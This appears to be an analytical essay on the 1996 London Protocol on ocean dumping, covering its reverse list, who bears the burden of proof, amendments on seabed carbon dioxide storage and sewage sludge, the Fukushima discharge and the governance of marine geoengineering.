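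## Does a reverse list put the burden of proof on the polluter?

The Protocol's reverse list puts only part of the burden of proof on the polluter. Anyone who wants to dump waste has to supply evidence about it, and may not dump it if it is too poorly described to assess. But nobody has to prove that dumping is harmless, and some doubts still count in the applicant's favour.

Campaigners have claimed more than this. *precaution at sea* (2006), a blog post by someone who had campaigned for reverse listing in the 1980s and 1990s, welcomed the Protocol's entry into force as a ban on dumping any waste "unless proven safe". The campaigner wrote that the aim had been to shift the burden of proof to those who wanted to dump.

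A waste outside the reverse list stays illegal to dump even if its owner proves that it is safe, while a listed waste can get a permit without such proof. "Unless proven safe" is therefore wrong in both cases. The Irish inspector, for example, recommended a permit for Drogheda's slightly contaminated mud because the risk looked small and manageable, although nobody had shown that it was zero. A burden of proof could lie in three places: in getting a category of waste onto the list, in getting a permit for a listed waste, and in the rule for missing evidence.

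### Getting a waste onto the list

Someone who carries a burden of proof can normally meet it with evidence, but no test result would make the factory owner's unstudied residue eligible for a permit, because the residue isn't on the list.

A government could propose adding the residue to the list, but Article 22, in the treaty text held by the IEA Database Project, has no rule about which side must prove what, or to what standard. Delegates who are unsure can vote no, and the dumping stays illegal, so in a loose political sense the burden is on whoever wants the change. But delegates could also vote no for economic or social reasons, even when the evidence of safety is excellent. The list therefore works more as an exclusion than as a burden of proof.

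The list also seldom decides real cases, since few owners would apply to dump something they know is not on it. According to *Ocean Dumping*, a chapter in Utrecht University's repository, dredged material accounted for 80 to 85 per cent of reported permits after the parties banned industrial waste and incineration. Dredged material is on the list, so for most applicants the burden of proof depends on the permit rules.

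### Getting a permit for a listed waste

So far, "burden of proof" has meant the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if doubt remains. Lawyers distinguish this from the burden of producing evidence. VanderZwaag (2011), in *The Precautionary Approach and the International Control of Toxic Chemicals*, describes proposals to shift both burdens to the people who create the risk.

The Protocol clearly puts most of the work of producing evidence on the applicant, but it is less firm about who pays. Article 3.2 only obliges parties to "endeavour to promote" practices under which those who dump bear the cost of meeting the requirements.

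There are good reasons for this arrangement. Kandala (2024), in *Contemporary International Environmental Law*, lists three common grounds for placing a burden of proof on one side: that side wants to change the status quo, has the best access to the information, or has more money and power. A port usually knows more about its own berths than a nearby fishing cooperative, and can better afford a laboratory. The status quo argument depends on what the law treats as normal, and the Protocol reversed that for unlisted wastes.

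The burden of persuasion is more mixed. An application "shall demonstrate that appropriate consideration has been given" to re-use, recycling and the other options. Showing this is much easier than proving that the dumping will not harm the sea. The Protocol has no sentence like the stricter one in the World Charter for Nature of 1982, which, as Kandala reports, requires the proponents of activities that may harm nature to demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage.

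Doubt about alternatives to dumping can even help the applicant. The rule on re-use, recycling and treatment requires the authority to refuse a permit only if it "determines" that a suitable opportunity exists. Suppose a port reports that turning its mud into bricks would be far too expensive, and the authority suspects that the port has inflated the figures but can't show it. The authority has not determined that a suitable opportunity exists, so this rule does not require it to refuse. It could still demand better figures or decide that the port has not considered the options properly, but the treaty leaves those choices to its judgement.

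National practice can be stricter. *The 1996 Protocol to the London Dumping Convention and the Brent Spar* (1997) cites a House of Lords report on disused offshore structures. According to that report, owners in Britain could not get a permit to dump a structure until they had examined every possibility of re-use and established that none was feasible. Doubt about re-use therefore counted against the owner.

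### When evidence is missing

Paragraph 7 of Annex 2, which bans dumping poorly described waste, does the most to shift the burden of proof to the polluter. It applies when information about the waste is missing, whereas most other provisions apply only when someone already has evidence. Article 3.1 requires a reason to believe that harm is likely, the rule on alternatives requires a finding that one exists, and the Action List requires a measurement above a set level. Paragraph 7 is also mandatory and has no exception for disproportionate costs.

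Paragraph 7 would move the burden of proof under either kind of list, which fits the 1994 working group's finding that neither list had a scientific or technical advantage. If governments had adopted the reverse list but kept the 1972 wording, under which an authority merely "should consider" whether the science was adequate, a lenient authority could have permitted a port to dump mud that nobody had tested. If they had kept the prohibition list and added paragraph 7, the factory owner could not have dumped the unstudied residue, because no authority could have assessed it.

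The reverse list keeps out unfamiliar wastes even when their owners have studied them thoroughly, so it is stricter than a reversed burden of proof and harder to justify on the evidence alone.

Annex 2 treats different kinds of doubt differently:

| What remains in doubt | Result under Annex 2 |
|---|---|
| What the waste contains, so that nobody can assess it properly | The authority must refuse |
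| Whether contaminants between the two Action List levels matter | No decision until there is a more detailed assessment |
| What the waste would do at the proposed site | The annex recommends dropping the option |
| Whether a suitable way to re-use the waste exists | The authority does not have to refuse |
| Whether dumping under an existing permit has done harm | The permit normally continues until the authority changes or revokes it |

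The burden is thus heaviest on the applicant at the start of the process, and lightest once dumping has begun.

VanderZwaag reports that most of the nearly 80,000 chemicals on the market in the United States lacked basic toxicological information. A prohibition list can't keep up with that many chemicals. The Stockholm Convention on persistent chemicals, for instance, initially targeted only twelve substances, according to *Canada and the Precautionary Principle/Approach in Ocean and Coastal Management* (VanderZwaag, Fuller and Myers, 2018), a paper prepared for a 2002 conference.

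Paragraph 7 still leaves the authority considerable discretion, because the authority decides how poor a description has to be before assessment becomes impossible. The guidelines that exempt some clean sand from full testing are one sensible use of that discretion, but a careless authority could approve an application with little supporting information.

### What the precautionary approach leaves to governments

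Article 3.1, on the precautionary approach, lowers the standard of proof but shifts the burden very little. The side that fears harm still has to give a reason to believe that harm is likely.

The Protocol uses the term "precautionary approach" rather than "precautionary principle". VanderZwaag notes that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also prefers "approach", partly because people associate "precautionary principle" with shifting the burden of proof. Other writers treat the two terms as interchangeable, so the Protocol's wording is at most weak evidence against such a shift.

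Article 16.5 gives states a more concrete way to limit Article 3.1. If two parties can't settle a dispute about the Protocol within twelve months, either can normally take it to arbitration. But when a state joins, it may declare that disputes about Article 3.1 or 3.2 can go to arbitration only with its consent. Estonia did so in 2013, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Estonia still has to apply a precautionary approach, but another party that thinks it has failed to do so can't force it into arbitration.

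Norway and Iran made similar declarations, and China went further by requiring its written consent for arbitration of any dispute about the Protocol. These are four of the 56 parties the database lists, so most governments did not use the option. Article 16.5 does not cover Article 4 or Annex 2, so if Estonia issued a permit for untested mud, another party could still bring a case arguing that the permit broke paragraph 7. The drafters let states refuse arbitration over the general principle but not over the specific rules, which is another reason to look for the burden of proof in Annex 2.

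### The Pulp Mills judgment

A permit application and a lawsuit between states involve different burdens of proof. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, discusses the burden in decision-making separately from the burden in settling disputes. A port may have to satisfy its national authority to get a permit, but a neighbouring country that challenges the permit may have to prove its own case.

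The leading judgment on this question is the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), which concerns a different treaty, the 1975 Statute on the river. Argentina argued that the Statute's precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof, and that the Statute put the burden equally on both countries. Uruguay replied that no explicit provision of the Statute reversed the burden.

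The Court rejected Argentina's argument. It started from the principle that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. It accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the Statute, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof. It also found nothing in the Statute that placed the burden equally on both sides. But it expected the respondent to cooperate by providing any evidence it had.

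The River Uruguay judgment seriously weakens the argument that Article 3.1 reverses the burden by itself. A general commitment to precaution did not reverse the burden in that case, and it is hard to see why similar words would do so for the sea. The judgment is less damaging to arguments based on paragraph 7, which states expressly what must happen when information is missing. A country challenging a permit under the Protocol would probably still have to prove its claim, but it could claim that the file lacked the data for a proper assessment. That is much easier to prove than damage to a fishery, particularly if the other government has to hand over the file.

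*Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* criticised the Court for declining to dwell on the principles of prevention and precaution, although both countries had invoked them. The opinion doesn't change the ruling on the burden of proof.

### What legal scholars make of the Protocol

VanderZwaag and his co-authors give the Protocol more credit than they give almost any other environmental treaty, calling ocean dumping the only sector in which international law had put a "direct and strong precautionary vision" into operation. In his 2011 article, VanderZwaag again treats the reverse list as a strong form of precaution. His case also rests on the waste prevention audits and the ban on dumping poorly characterised waste.

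*Ocean Dumping* is more sceptical, arguing that in practice reverse listing "does not substantially change the previous regime", because parties could already dump the wastes on the new list under the amended Convention. It treats other changes as the important ones, such as the wider definition of dumping and the ban on exporting waste for dumping.

The chapter is right about most of the wastes that ports and companies wanted to dump in 1996. But it compares only wastes that governments had already named, and a reverse list matters most for the rest, such as a new kind of hospital waste. The comparison also leaves out the rule on missing evidence. Both readings can be correct if VanderZwaag describes the Protocol as a whole and the chapter describes the list.

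Scholars also disagree about whether to reverse the burden. Kandala argues that modern environmental law has already reversed it, and cites Judge Wolfrum of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, who called the reversal a consequence of the precautionary principle. Kandala also says the International Court of Justice supports the reversal, which is hard to reconcile with *Pulp Mills*. VanderZwaag found that international tribunals had been cautious, and that neither of these two courts had decided whether precaution was a rule of customary law. He also reports that some sceptics think the decisions involved are political choices among values, and would rather strengthen public participation than reverse the burden.

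According to Kandala, the scholar Wiener objects that reversing the burden of proof replaces "innocent until proven guilty" with "guilty until proven innocent". But as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) explains, criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. They chose their default by comparing the harm done by each kind of mistake. The same reasoning could favour the opposite default for permits, because refusing one costs a port money, while wrongly granting one may damage a fishery for decades.

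### Why the default matters in a small survey

Suppose scientists want to know whether dumping has reduced the number of animals on the seabed. They take ten samples at the dump site and ten at a similar, undisturbed site. A typical sample from undisturbed seabed contains 100 animals, but the count varies naturally, with a standard deviation of 40. Dumping has in fact reduced the average to 80, a fall of half a standard deviation. (All these counts are invented.)

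The scientists run a standard two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, so when there is no difference between the sites, they will wrongly find one in one case out of twenty. With so few samples, the averages at the two sites have to differ by about 38 animals to be statistically significant, but the true difference is only 20. The scientists will therefore miss the harm about 82 per cent of the time.

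If objectors carry the burden of proof, the dumping will probably continue. A headline might then report that a scientific survey "found no significant effect", which would be true but not very informative.

Now suppose that the polluter has to show that any effect is smaller than half a standard deviation, or 20 animals. The scientists must rule out both a fall and a rise of that size, usually with two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level. With ten samples at each site, the margin of error is about 31 animals either way, so even an estimate of zero would fail. Even if the dumping has no effect, the scientists need about 70 samples at each site for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

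The chance that dumping goes ahead under each rule, assuming independent samples and roughly bell-shaped variation, is as follows:

| Samples at each site | True effect | Objector must show harm | Polluter must show the effect is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fall of 20 animals | 82% | Under 1% |
| 10 | None | 95% | Under 1% |
| 70 | Fall of 20 animals | 16% | 5% |
| 70 | None | 95% | 80% |

With ten samples, the decision depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof and hardly at all on the state of the seabed. With 70 samples, either rule usually leads to the right decision.

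The burden of proof affects both who wins when there is too little evidence and how much evidence exists. A polluter that must show that the effect is small gains from a better survey, but if objectors must show harm, the polluter has no reason to pay for more than ten samples, because a weak survey works in its favour.

The Protocol is less strict than the last column. It requires enough information for a proper assessment, which expert judgement can supply, and it sets no statistical test. Field surveys that start by assuming no change are closer to the rule that objectors must show harm, so a small monitoring programme that finds no change is weak evidence that the permit was a good idea.

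*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) discusses the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that anyone who sets a significance level has to choose a balance between false positives and false negatives. A stricter test raises fewer false alarms about harmless dumping but misses more real harm, and the choice of level depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When should a government allow dumping?

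A simple decision rule puts those costs together. Let *p* be the probability that dumping causes harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the benefit of dumping compared with the best alternative. A government should allow dumping when

*p* × *H* < *B*.

Suppose a port can dump its mud for €1 million or send it to a landfill for €3 million, and the landfill poses negligible risk. If dumping goes wrong, it will destroy a shellfishery worth €50 million. Then *B* is €2 million, and the port should dump only if the probability of that loss is below 2/50, or 4 per cent.

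If a builder offers to take the mud for €1.2 million, *B* falls to €0.2 million and the acceptable probability falls to 0.4 per cent, a tenth of what it was. Dumping becomes harder to justify even though nobody has learned anything new about the mud. This is why the search for alternatives matters so much in Annex 2.

The rule also applies beyond waste. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) derives the same threshold for someone who sees the grass move and must decide whether to avoid a possibly dangerous encounter. The threshold is the extra loss from avoidance, divided by the extra loss from a bad encounter over a good one. The Hand rule in law is closely related. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) describes it as holding a company negligent if it could have prevented a loss for less than the probability of the loss times its size. Courts apply it after somebody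 has been hurt, whereas a permitting authority has to make the comparison in advance.

The authority often doesn't know *p*. If the port's experts think it is 1 per cent and the shellfish farmers' experts think it is 10 per cent, the rule gives opposite answers for the two estimates, so the authority needs a default. It makes sense for the polluter to carry the burden when the possible harm is large and the alternative is cheap, because the rule then favours refusal even at low probabilities. If the harm is small and the alternative is very expensive, it makes more sense for the objector to carry it. Paragraph 7 requires a usable description in every case, but the port can usually provide one by paying for tests.

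Some advocates of precaution would reserve the strict default for much worse dangers. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, places the burden of proof on the proposer, who must show near-certain safety, but only where the harm could be systemic and involve irreversible ruin. Dumping most harbour mud would not meet that condition, since the damage would stay around one site. The decision rule supports the Protocol's strictness even without a risk of catastrophe, because society loses little by refusing a modest risk at sea if there is a safe and affordable alternative on land.

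### Can strict precaution forbid every option?

That defence depends on the alternative being safe. VanderZwaag lists *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, among the works critical of precaution. Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because acting and failing to act both carry risks. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both.

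If a government demanded proof of harmlessness for every way of dealing with contaminated mud from a port, it could not choose any of them. Mud dumped at sea may poison shellfish. On land, the contaminants may leak into groundwater, and hundreds of lorries have to carry the mud through a town. If the port leaves the mud where it is, the channel silts up and a ship may run aground.

The Protocol mostly avoids this by having authorities compare options under Annex 2. Because Article 3.3 forbids shifting damage from one part of the environment to another, an authority can't treat the land as free of risk, and it doesn't have to refuse a permit when the alternative has undue risks of its own. In the decision rule, the alternative's risks belong in *B*. If the €3 million landfill has a 5 per cent chance of causing €10 million of damage to a water supply, its expected cost rises by €0.5 million,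 and the acceptable probability of disaster at sea rises from 4 to 5 per cent.

Paragraph 14 partly brings back Sunstein's problem. It recommends dropping any disposal option, on land or at sea, whose likely effects nobody can determine. If the information is poor for every option, an authority that followed this advice would have none left. Because the wording is "should", the authority can still choose the least bad option, but this also weakens the burden on the polluter. Article 8 separately allows exceptional permits in emergencies that have "no other feasible solution".

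The reply is much weaker for wastes outside the reverse list. An authority does not compare the risks of dumping the factory's residue with those of burying it, because Article 4 prohibits dumping it. Article 3.3 doesn't help the owner, since it gives an authority no power to permit an unlisted waste. Even if burial were worse for the environment, the authority would have to refuse the permit, and except in an emergency, the only remedy would be to change the list.

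## What happens to activities the list did not foresee?

Under the Protocol, a new kind of waste stays illegal to dump until the parties add it to the list. But the ban applies only to dumping, and a lot of pollution reaches the sea in ways the treaty doesn't define as dumping. To bring a new activity outside that definition under the treaty, governments generally have to amend its articles, which has taken them far longer than changing the list.

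### What the ban does not cover

The largest gap is pollution from land. Some mines pipe their tailings (the crushed rock left after processing) from the shore into deep water, and the Protocol requires no permit for this. In 2024 the parties discussed a best-practice guide for this kind of disposal, submitted by an association of dredging organisations. According to the London Convention/London Protocol's *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting* (2024), some delegations feared that official guidance would encourage the practice, and one was not sure the matter was the parties' business. The parties took the guidance no further.

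The definition of dumping also excludes waste from a ship's normal operation, such as a cruise ship's own sewage. Other treaties deal with those discharges. In the text held by the IEA Database Project, the exclusion doesn't cover waste that a ship carries for disposal, or residues from treating such waste on board, so the owner of a waste barge can't describe disposal as the barge's normal operation.

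The broad exclusion for offshore oil, gas and mining covers waste "directly arising from, or related to" exploration, extraction and associated offshore processing. An oil company can discharge drilling waste without a dumping permit, but it needs one to sink the platform.

The exclusion for placing things in the sea for a purpose other than disposal lets companies lay cables and build wind farms. Under the 1996 text, owners can also abandon cables, pipelines and research devices that they originally placed for such a purpose, even decades later, without it counting as dumping.

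The Protocol is less strict in two other cases. In internal waters, such as many harbours and estuaries, each government may either apply the Protocol or use "other effective permitting and regulatory measures". Warships and other state vessels with immunity are exempt, but their governments must ensure that these vessels act consistently with the Protocol's purpose.

In emergencies, by contrast, somebody has to justify the dumping. A ship's captain may throw cargo overboard in a storm if this "appears to be the only way of averting the threat" and there is "every probability" that it will do less damage than the alternative. That standard is demanding, but the captain applies it during the storm and others can check the decision only afterwards. A government that wants to issue an emergency permit under Article 8 must first consult IMO and the countries likely to be affected, and must follow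 IMO's recommendations as far as time allows. A party can waive its right to issue such permits.

Nobody is sure whether the definition covers some newer activities, such as launch companies letting spent rocket stages fall into the sea. The Protocol covers disposal from "airborne craft of any type whatsoever", which might include a rocket, but a company could reply that dropping a stage is part of the rocket's normal operation. The parties discussed this in 2023 and again in 2024, when they asked for more information and closer contact with the United Nations committee on outer space. Meanwhile, Britain's MMO was already considering a licence application from a German company whose launches might drop parts in British waters.

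New materials can also fall within a category the parties have already listed. The reverse list includes "vessels", and the parties have spent several years drafting guidance on how to keep old fibreglass boats out of the sea. Recycling is one fairly cheap alternative to dumping them. Sweden told the 2024 meeting that it supports the recycling of about 490 leisure boats a year for roughly €400,000, or a little over €800 a boat. An authority deciding whether recycling has "disproportionate costs" could start from a figure like that.

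### The Fukushima dispute

In August 2023 the operator of the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan began releasing treated water into the Pacific. The treatment removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The operator dilutes the water with seawater and sends it through a tunnel that opens on the seabed about a kilometre from the shore.

Japan says this is a discharge from land, not dumping. Critics, including China and Greenpeace, have argued that the dumping treaties cover it because the tunnel is a man-made structure at sea. Treated water is not in any category on the reverse list, so if the tunnel counts as a structure at sea, the release is illegal however small the dose of radiation. If the tunnel counts as part of the land, the Protocol would not require a permit even for a much larger dose, though nuclear safety rules and the law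 of the sea would still apply.

Japan's reading fits the wording better. The definition names vessels, aircraft and platforms before it mentions other structures, and a tunnel fed from the shore looks more like an ordinary outfall than like any of these. If every outlet on the seabed counted as a structure at sea, the Protocol would also forbid many cities' sewage outfalls, which nobody seems to have intended. Still, the critics have identified an awkward feature of the treaty. Whether it applies depends on the route the water takes to the sea, which has no bearing on how tritium affects fish.

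The parties have not settled the question. The London Convention/London Protocol report records that in 2023 they noted the views expressed on radioactive waste and invited delegations to keep sharing information.

### Changing an annex or an article

The reverse list is in an annex, while the definition of dumping and the ban on exports are in the articles. Amending an annex or an article requires a two-thirds vote at a meeting, but the procedures after the vote are very different.

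Under Article 22, an amendment to the list binds every party 100 days after adoption, except those that declare within that time that they can't accept it. A party can later withdraw its objection.

Under Article 21, an amendment to the articles takes effect only after two-thirds of all the parties have formally accepted it, and it binds only the parties that have accepted it. A government that does nothing is not bound, and its inaction helps keep the amendment from taking effect for everyone else. For a new list, however, silence counts as consent.

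The number of acceptances needed to reach two-thirds also rises as more states join the treaty. When the Protocol came into force with the consent of 26 states, 18 acceptances would have been enough. With 55 parties, 37 are needed, and a fifty-sixth would raise the number to 38.

Tim Dixon works for IEAGHG, a carbon capture research organisation that attends the meetings as an observer. In *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, Dixon (2025) counted the acceptances of the two pending amendments. The table shows them alongside the two changes to the list.

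| Change | Where in the Protocol | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide storage under the seabed allowed | Annex 1 | November 2006 | February 2007 |
| Export of carbon dioxide for storage allowed | Article 6 | 2009 | No: 15 of the 37 acceptances needed by late 2025 |
| Marine geoengineering regulated | New Article 6bis and two new annexes | October 2013 | No: 9 of the 37 acceptances needed by late 2025 |
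| Sewage sludge removed | Annex 1 | October 2022 | January 2023, except for objectors |

### Carbon dioxide under the seabed

Engineers can inject carbon dioxide captured at power stations and factories into porous rock deep below the seabed. The Protocol counts storage in the seabed as dumping, and its 1996 list did not include carbon dioxide. It therefore prohibited injection from a ship or platform as soon as it took effect.

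The parties changed this at their first meeting, less than eight months later. They added carbon dioxide streams to Annex 1 on three conditions: the gas must go into a geological formation beneath the seabed, it must consist overwhelmingly of carbon dioxide, and nobody may add other waste to the stream as a way of disposing of that waste. Releasing the gas into the water remained illegal.

The definition still produces odd boundaries. The Protocol does not apply to stores under the seabed that can be reached only from land, so a company that drilled sideways from the coast into the same rock would need no dumping permit. A gas platform that strips carbon dioxide from its own gas and reinjects it could probably rely on the exclusion for offshore extraction.

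The quick amendment is the best evidence both that a reverse list need not block new technology and that governments can add to it too readily. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes injection beneath the sea as "effectively irreversible on human timescales" and adds that a leak could be impossible to remedy. The parties allowed such injection before any of them had issued a permit under the Protocol's rules for it, and they adopted detailed guidelines only in 2007.

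This worry has good answers. Each project still needs an assessment under Annex 2, which has to compare injection with the alternative. Often the alternative is to release the carbon dioxide into the air, where it warms the climate and makes the sea more acidic. Waiting for decades of monitoring data would also have meant forbidding the projects that could supply it.

Nearly two decades after the amendment, few projects have provided evidence by which to judge it. The United States said in 2024 that it had no operational offshore projects. Dixon reports that in 2025 the parties' scientists paused a survey of how countries were applying the guidelines, to wait for more experience. At the 2024 meeting, Greenpeace argued that the Protocol's duty to reduce the need for dumping applies to carbon dioxide too. This seems right, since Annex 2 makes no exception for carbon dioxide.

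### Exporting carbon dioxide

The amendment solved the problem only for countries with suitable rock beneath their own waters. Governments presumably banned the export of waste for dumping to stop rich countries from sending waste to places with weaker rules. But the ban also stopped Belgium from sending carbon dioxide to Norway, even though both governments wanted the trade and Norway applies the Protocol itself.

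In 2009 the parties adopted an amendment that allows these exports if the countries concerned have made an agreement or arrangement. Because the amendment changes an article, Belgium and Norway could not just wait 100 days for it to take effect. Norway accepted it in July 2011, and the London Convention/London Protocol report lists only five more acceptances by the end of 2019, from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Iran, Finland and Estonia.

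In 2019 the parties got around their own rule by agreeing that countries could apply the amendment provisionally, before it entered into force, if they deposited a declaration with IMO. Dixon counted twelve such declarations by November 2025 and ten bilateral agreements, many of them with Norway. He credits the 2019 decision with making possible Norway's Northern Lights project, which began operating in 2025. Switzerland has no coast, so it can use storage at sea only through the amendment, which its delegates called "an absolute necessity".

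Three countries accepted the amendment in the year before Dixon's count. At that pace the remaining 22 acceptances would take about seven more years. But the date of entry into force hardly matters any longer to the countries that most wanted the change, which may be one reason other governments are in no hurry.

Provisional application has weakened one safeguard. Countries are supposed to notify IMO of their agreements, so that others can see who is responsible for the permit and for any leak. Denmark told the 2024 meeting that it had agreements with five countries, but IMO had been notified of only one. IMO's staff knew of other agreements that no government had reported to them.

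### Removing sewage sludge

Sewage sludge was a candidate for removal as early as 1995, but it stayed on the list for 26 years after the Protocol's adoption. The parties removed it in October 2022 through a resolution that took effect on 15 January 2023.

The London Convention/London Protocol report names Canada, China and Finland as parties that had declared they could not accept the removal of sewage sludge from the list at that time. A country that rejects a removal stays under the older, looser list, so sewage sludge remained eligible for a permit in those three countries.

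The objections mattered less than this suggests. When Greenpeace asked for an explanation in 2024, Finland said that its law already prohibited dumping sludge and that a proposal to accept the amendment was before parliament. China said its domestic procedures were under way. Canada said it had deposited its acceptance in 2022. South Africa, which had not objected, was still revising its legislation but said it had never issued a permit for sludge.

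The 100-day rule seems to have given these countries' legislatures too little time, but their sewage works do not seem to have had trouble complying. The much longer delay came before the vote. No deadline required anyone to raise the subject while many countries still wanted to dump sludge, and once few did, removing it from the list meant giving up little.

### Why dumping rules did not fit geoengineering

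Marine geoengineering means deliberately altering natural processes in the sea, usually to slow climate change. Ocean fertilisation was the first such technique to worry the parties. In large parts of the ocean, plankton lack iron, so a ship can scatter an iron compound and start a bloom. The plankton take up carbon dioxide as they grow, and when they die, some of that carbon sinks. But fertilisation might also disrupt food webs or cause harmful algal blooms.

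The dumping rules can be applied to ocean fertilisation in two ways, both unsatisfactory. Someone who adds iron to the sea to fertilise plankton isn't trying to get rid of the iron, so this looks like placement for a purpose other than disposal, which is excluded from the definition of dumping and needs no permit. But if fertilisation is contrary to the Protocol's aims, the exclusion doesn't apply and the activity counts as dumping. Iron compounds for fertilising plankton are not on the reverse list, so even a small scientific experiment would then be illegal.

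Annex 2 would also be the wrong assessment. An authority would have to ask whether the applicant could produce less of the iron or recycle it, even though the applicant had bought it to put in the sea. An Action List would help little, because it screens for toxic contaminants, while the main danger of fertilisation is the bloom that the operator wants to create.

The parties first dealt with ocean fertilisation by interpreting the definition of dumping. In 2008 they resolved that it should not be allowed except for legitimate scientific research. They treated such research as placement, which that definition excludes, and all other fertilisation as contrary to the treaties' aims. In 2010 they added an assessment framework for deciding which projects were legitimate research. These resolutions gave governments a common policy, but governments disagree about how far such resolutions bind them.

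### How the 2013 amendment works

In October 2013 the parties adopted an amendment that would turn this policy into treaty law. A new Article 6bis bars parties from letting anyone place matter in the sea from ships, aircraft or structures at sea for any geoengineering activity listed in a new Annex 4, unless the listing allows permits for that activity. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed so far. It may receive a permit only as legitimate scientific research, after an assessment under a new Annex 5.

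Annex 4 is therefore a prohibition list with an exception for research. IMO calls it a "positive list" of methods, of which only those "proven safe" may go ahead. That can't be right, because the one technique the parties have singled out for restriction would then be the only one they allowed. At the 2024 meeting, delegates discussed adding techniques to Annex 4 to bring them under control, which makes sense only for a prohibition list.

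So when governments wrote rules for a new kind of activity, 17 years after reversing the list for waste, they went back to the older method. Article 6bis does not cover unlisted techniques. An unlisted technique might still count as dumping if it is contrary to the Protocol's aims, but somebody would have to argue that it is.

The choice is defensible. Society usually loses little if waste can't be dumped at sea, but some geoengineering techniques might do a lot of good, and governments can't find out without experiments. A stricter rule can prevent those experiments. In 2024, Germany's delegates said that German law forbade all research on marine geoengineering except ocean fertilisation, the technique that had caused alarm in 2008. Ocean fertilisation was allowed because it was the only technique for which the law had a procedure. Germany was preparing to allow research on other techniques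 under the same procedure.

The exception for research raises a separate problem about money. Annex 5 says that economic interests should not influence the design, conduct or outcome of an experiment, and that nobody should make a financial gain directly from it. This prevents a company from presenting a commercial operation as research. But Dixon describes many private projects whose developers hope to earn carbon credits, with each credit representing a tonne of carbon dioxide removed. It is less clear whether a company may run an experiment now and later sell credits from the same method. In 2025 the parties asked a working group to find a common interpretation of the clause.

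### The talks on marine carbon removal

Commercial interest has meanwhile moved beyond iron to other methods that are not in Annex 4. Many companies now work on ocean alkalinity enhancement, which adds an alkaline substance to seawater so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide. Others want to sink seaweed or crop waste in deep water. The parties have also given priority to two unlisted methods of reflecting sunlight, brightening the surface of the sea and brightening the clouds above it.

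Whether the rules cover a trial still depends heavily on the definition of dumping. In Halifax, Canada, a company has been adding a hydroxide to the harbour in a three-year pilot. Canada's law on disposal at sea does not apply, because the company releases the material through an outfall on land. The 2013 amendment would not change this, since Article 6bis also covers only releases from ships, aircraft and structures at sea. Several American groups are also developing alkaline solutions for release from land.

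In another case, a German research ship released bales of seaweed in Norwegian waters in 2023. Norway had apparently authorised the work. German law would not permit the release if it counted as geoengineering, so Germany referred the case to its maritime agency. Two governments that had accepted the 2013 amendment seem to have treated the same release differently.

In 2024, a legal working group proposed a partial remedy, a resolution confirming which techniques the existing treaties already covered. According to Columbia Law School's *Upcoming Developments in International Governance of Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024), the draft urged parties, "on a voluntary basis", to limit alkalinity enhancement and biomass sinking to legitimate research and to defer or refuse deployment.

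Ocean Visions' *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution at the 46th Consultative Meeting* (2024) urged the parties to take no action on the draft, warning of a "direct negative impact" on research. It also said the resolution would add techniques to Annex 4, which the voluntary measures described by Columbia would not do. The first version appeared to have the support of more than 400 scientists, but several of those listed said publicly that they had not signed it, and Ocean Visions revised the statement. Some delegations at the meeting rejected the claim about research. Their objection had some merit because the draft allowed for research, although a small team could still find a full assessment expensive and slow.

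The governments could not agree on the resolution. Germany and the Netherlands supported working on it. The United States wanted better definitions first, and wording that would not prejudice later decisions about deployment. Britain opposed discussing a draft at that stage, saying that a resolution was binding. Japan held that resolutions were not legally binding, and objected even to the word "agree" because it might suggest that they were. The parties adopted no resolution and instead issued a statement about future work.

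They also disagreed about whether they could amend an amendment that was not yet in force. Under Article 22, a new annex tied to a change in the articles cannot take effect before that change does, so Annex 4 must wait until 37 parties accept Article 6bis. The Netherlands saw no problem with adding techniques in the meantime. Britain and China preferred to wait, and Finland did not want countries that had already accepted the 2013 text to have to amend their approvals. Waiting keeps the law simpler, but it has left a list that is supposed to be easy to update with one entry since 2013.

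The 2025 meeting did not resolve any of this. In IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, the parties noted the growing number of projects, including commercial ones, and undertook to "endeavour to develop a draft resolution". They asked working groups to refine the definitions of the four techniques, look at options for listing them, and suggest next steps for 2026. They also cited a progress report by a United Nations scientific advisory group, which found that marine carbon removal was at an early stage and would need large areas of ocean if used on a large scale.

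The working group was due to report to the next meeting in October 2026. That month, the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy* still found gaps in the rules and proposed a new authority under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. According to OSPAR (2026), the 2013 amendment had not entered into force, and work continued on extending the assessment frameworks to alkalinity enhancement and biomass sinking. Even if three more countries accept the amendment every year, as three did in the year to November 2025, it will not take effect until about 2035.

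### The 25-year review of radioactive waste

The Protocol schedules a review of only one of its prohibitions. Annex 1 requires the parties to complete a scientific study of all radioactive waste except high-level waste within 25 years of 20 February 1994, when the Convention's ban on dumping such waste took effect. They must then review the ban, and repeat both the study and the review every 25 years.

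The first deadline was 20 February 2019. It is unclear whether the parties completed the study on time, but the ban on dumping radioactive waste stays in place even if a study is late or inconclusive. The clause does not end the ban if the parties miss a deadline, and lifting the ban would take a two-thirds vote to amend the annex.

Some of the evidence a thorough review would need is ageing. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps an inventory of radioactive material dumped or lost at sea. It last updated the inventory between 2007 and 2015, and in 2024 it told the parties that they would have to request any new update.

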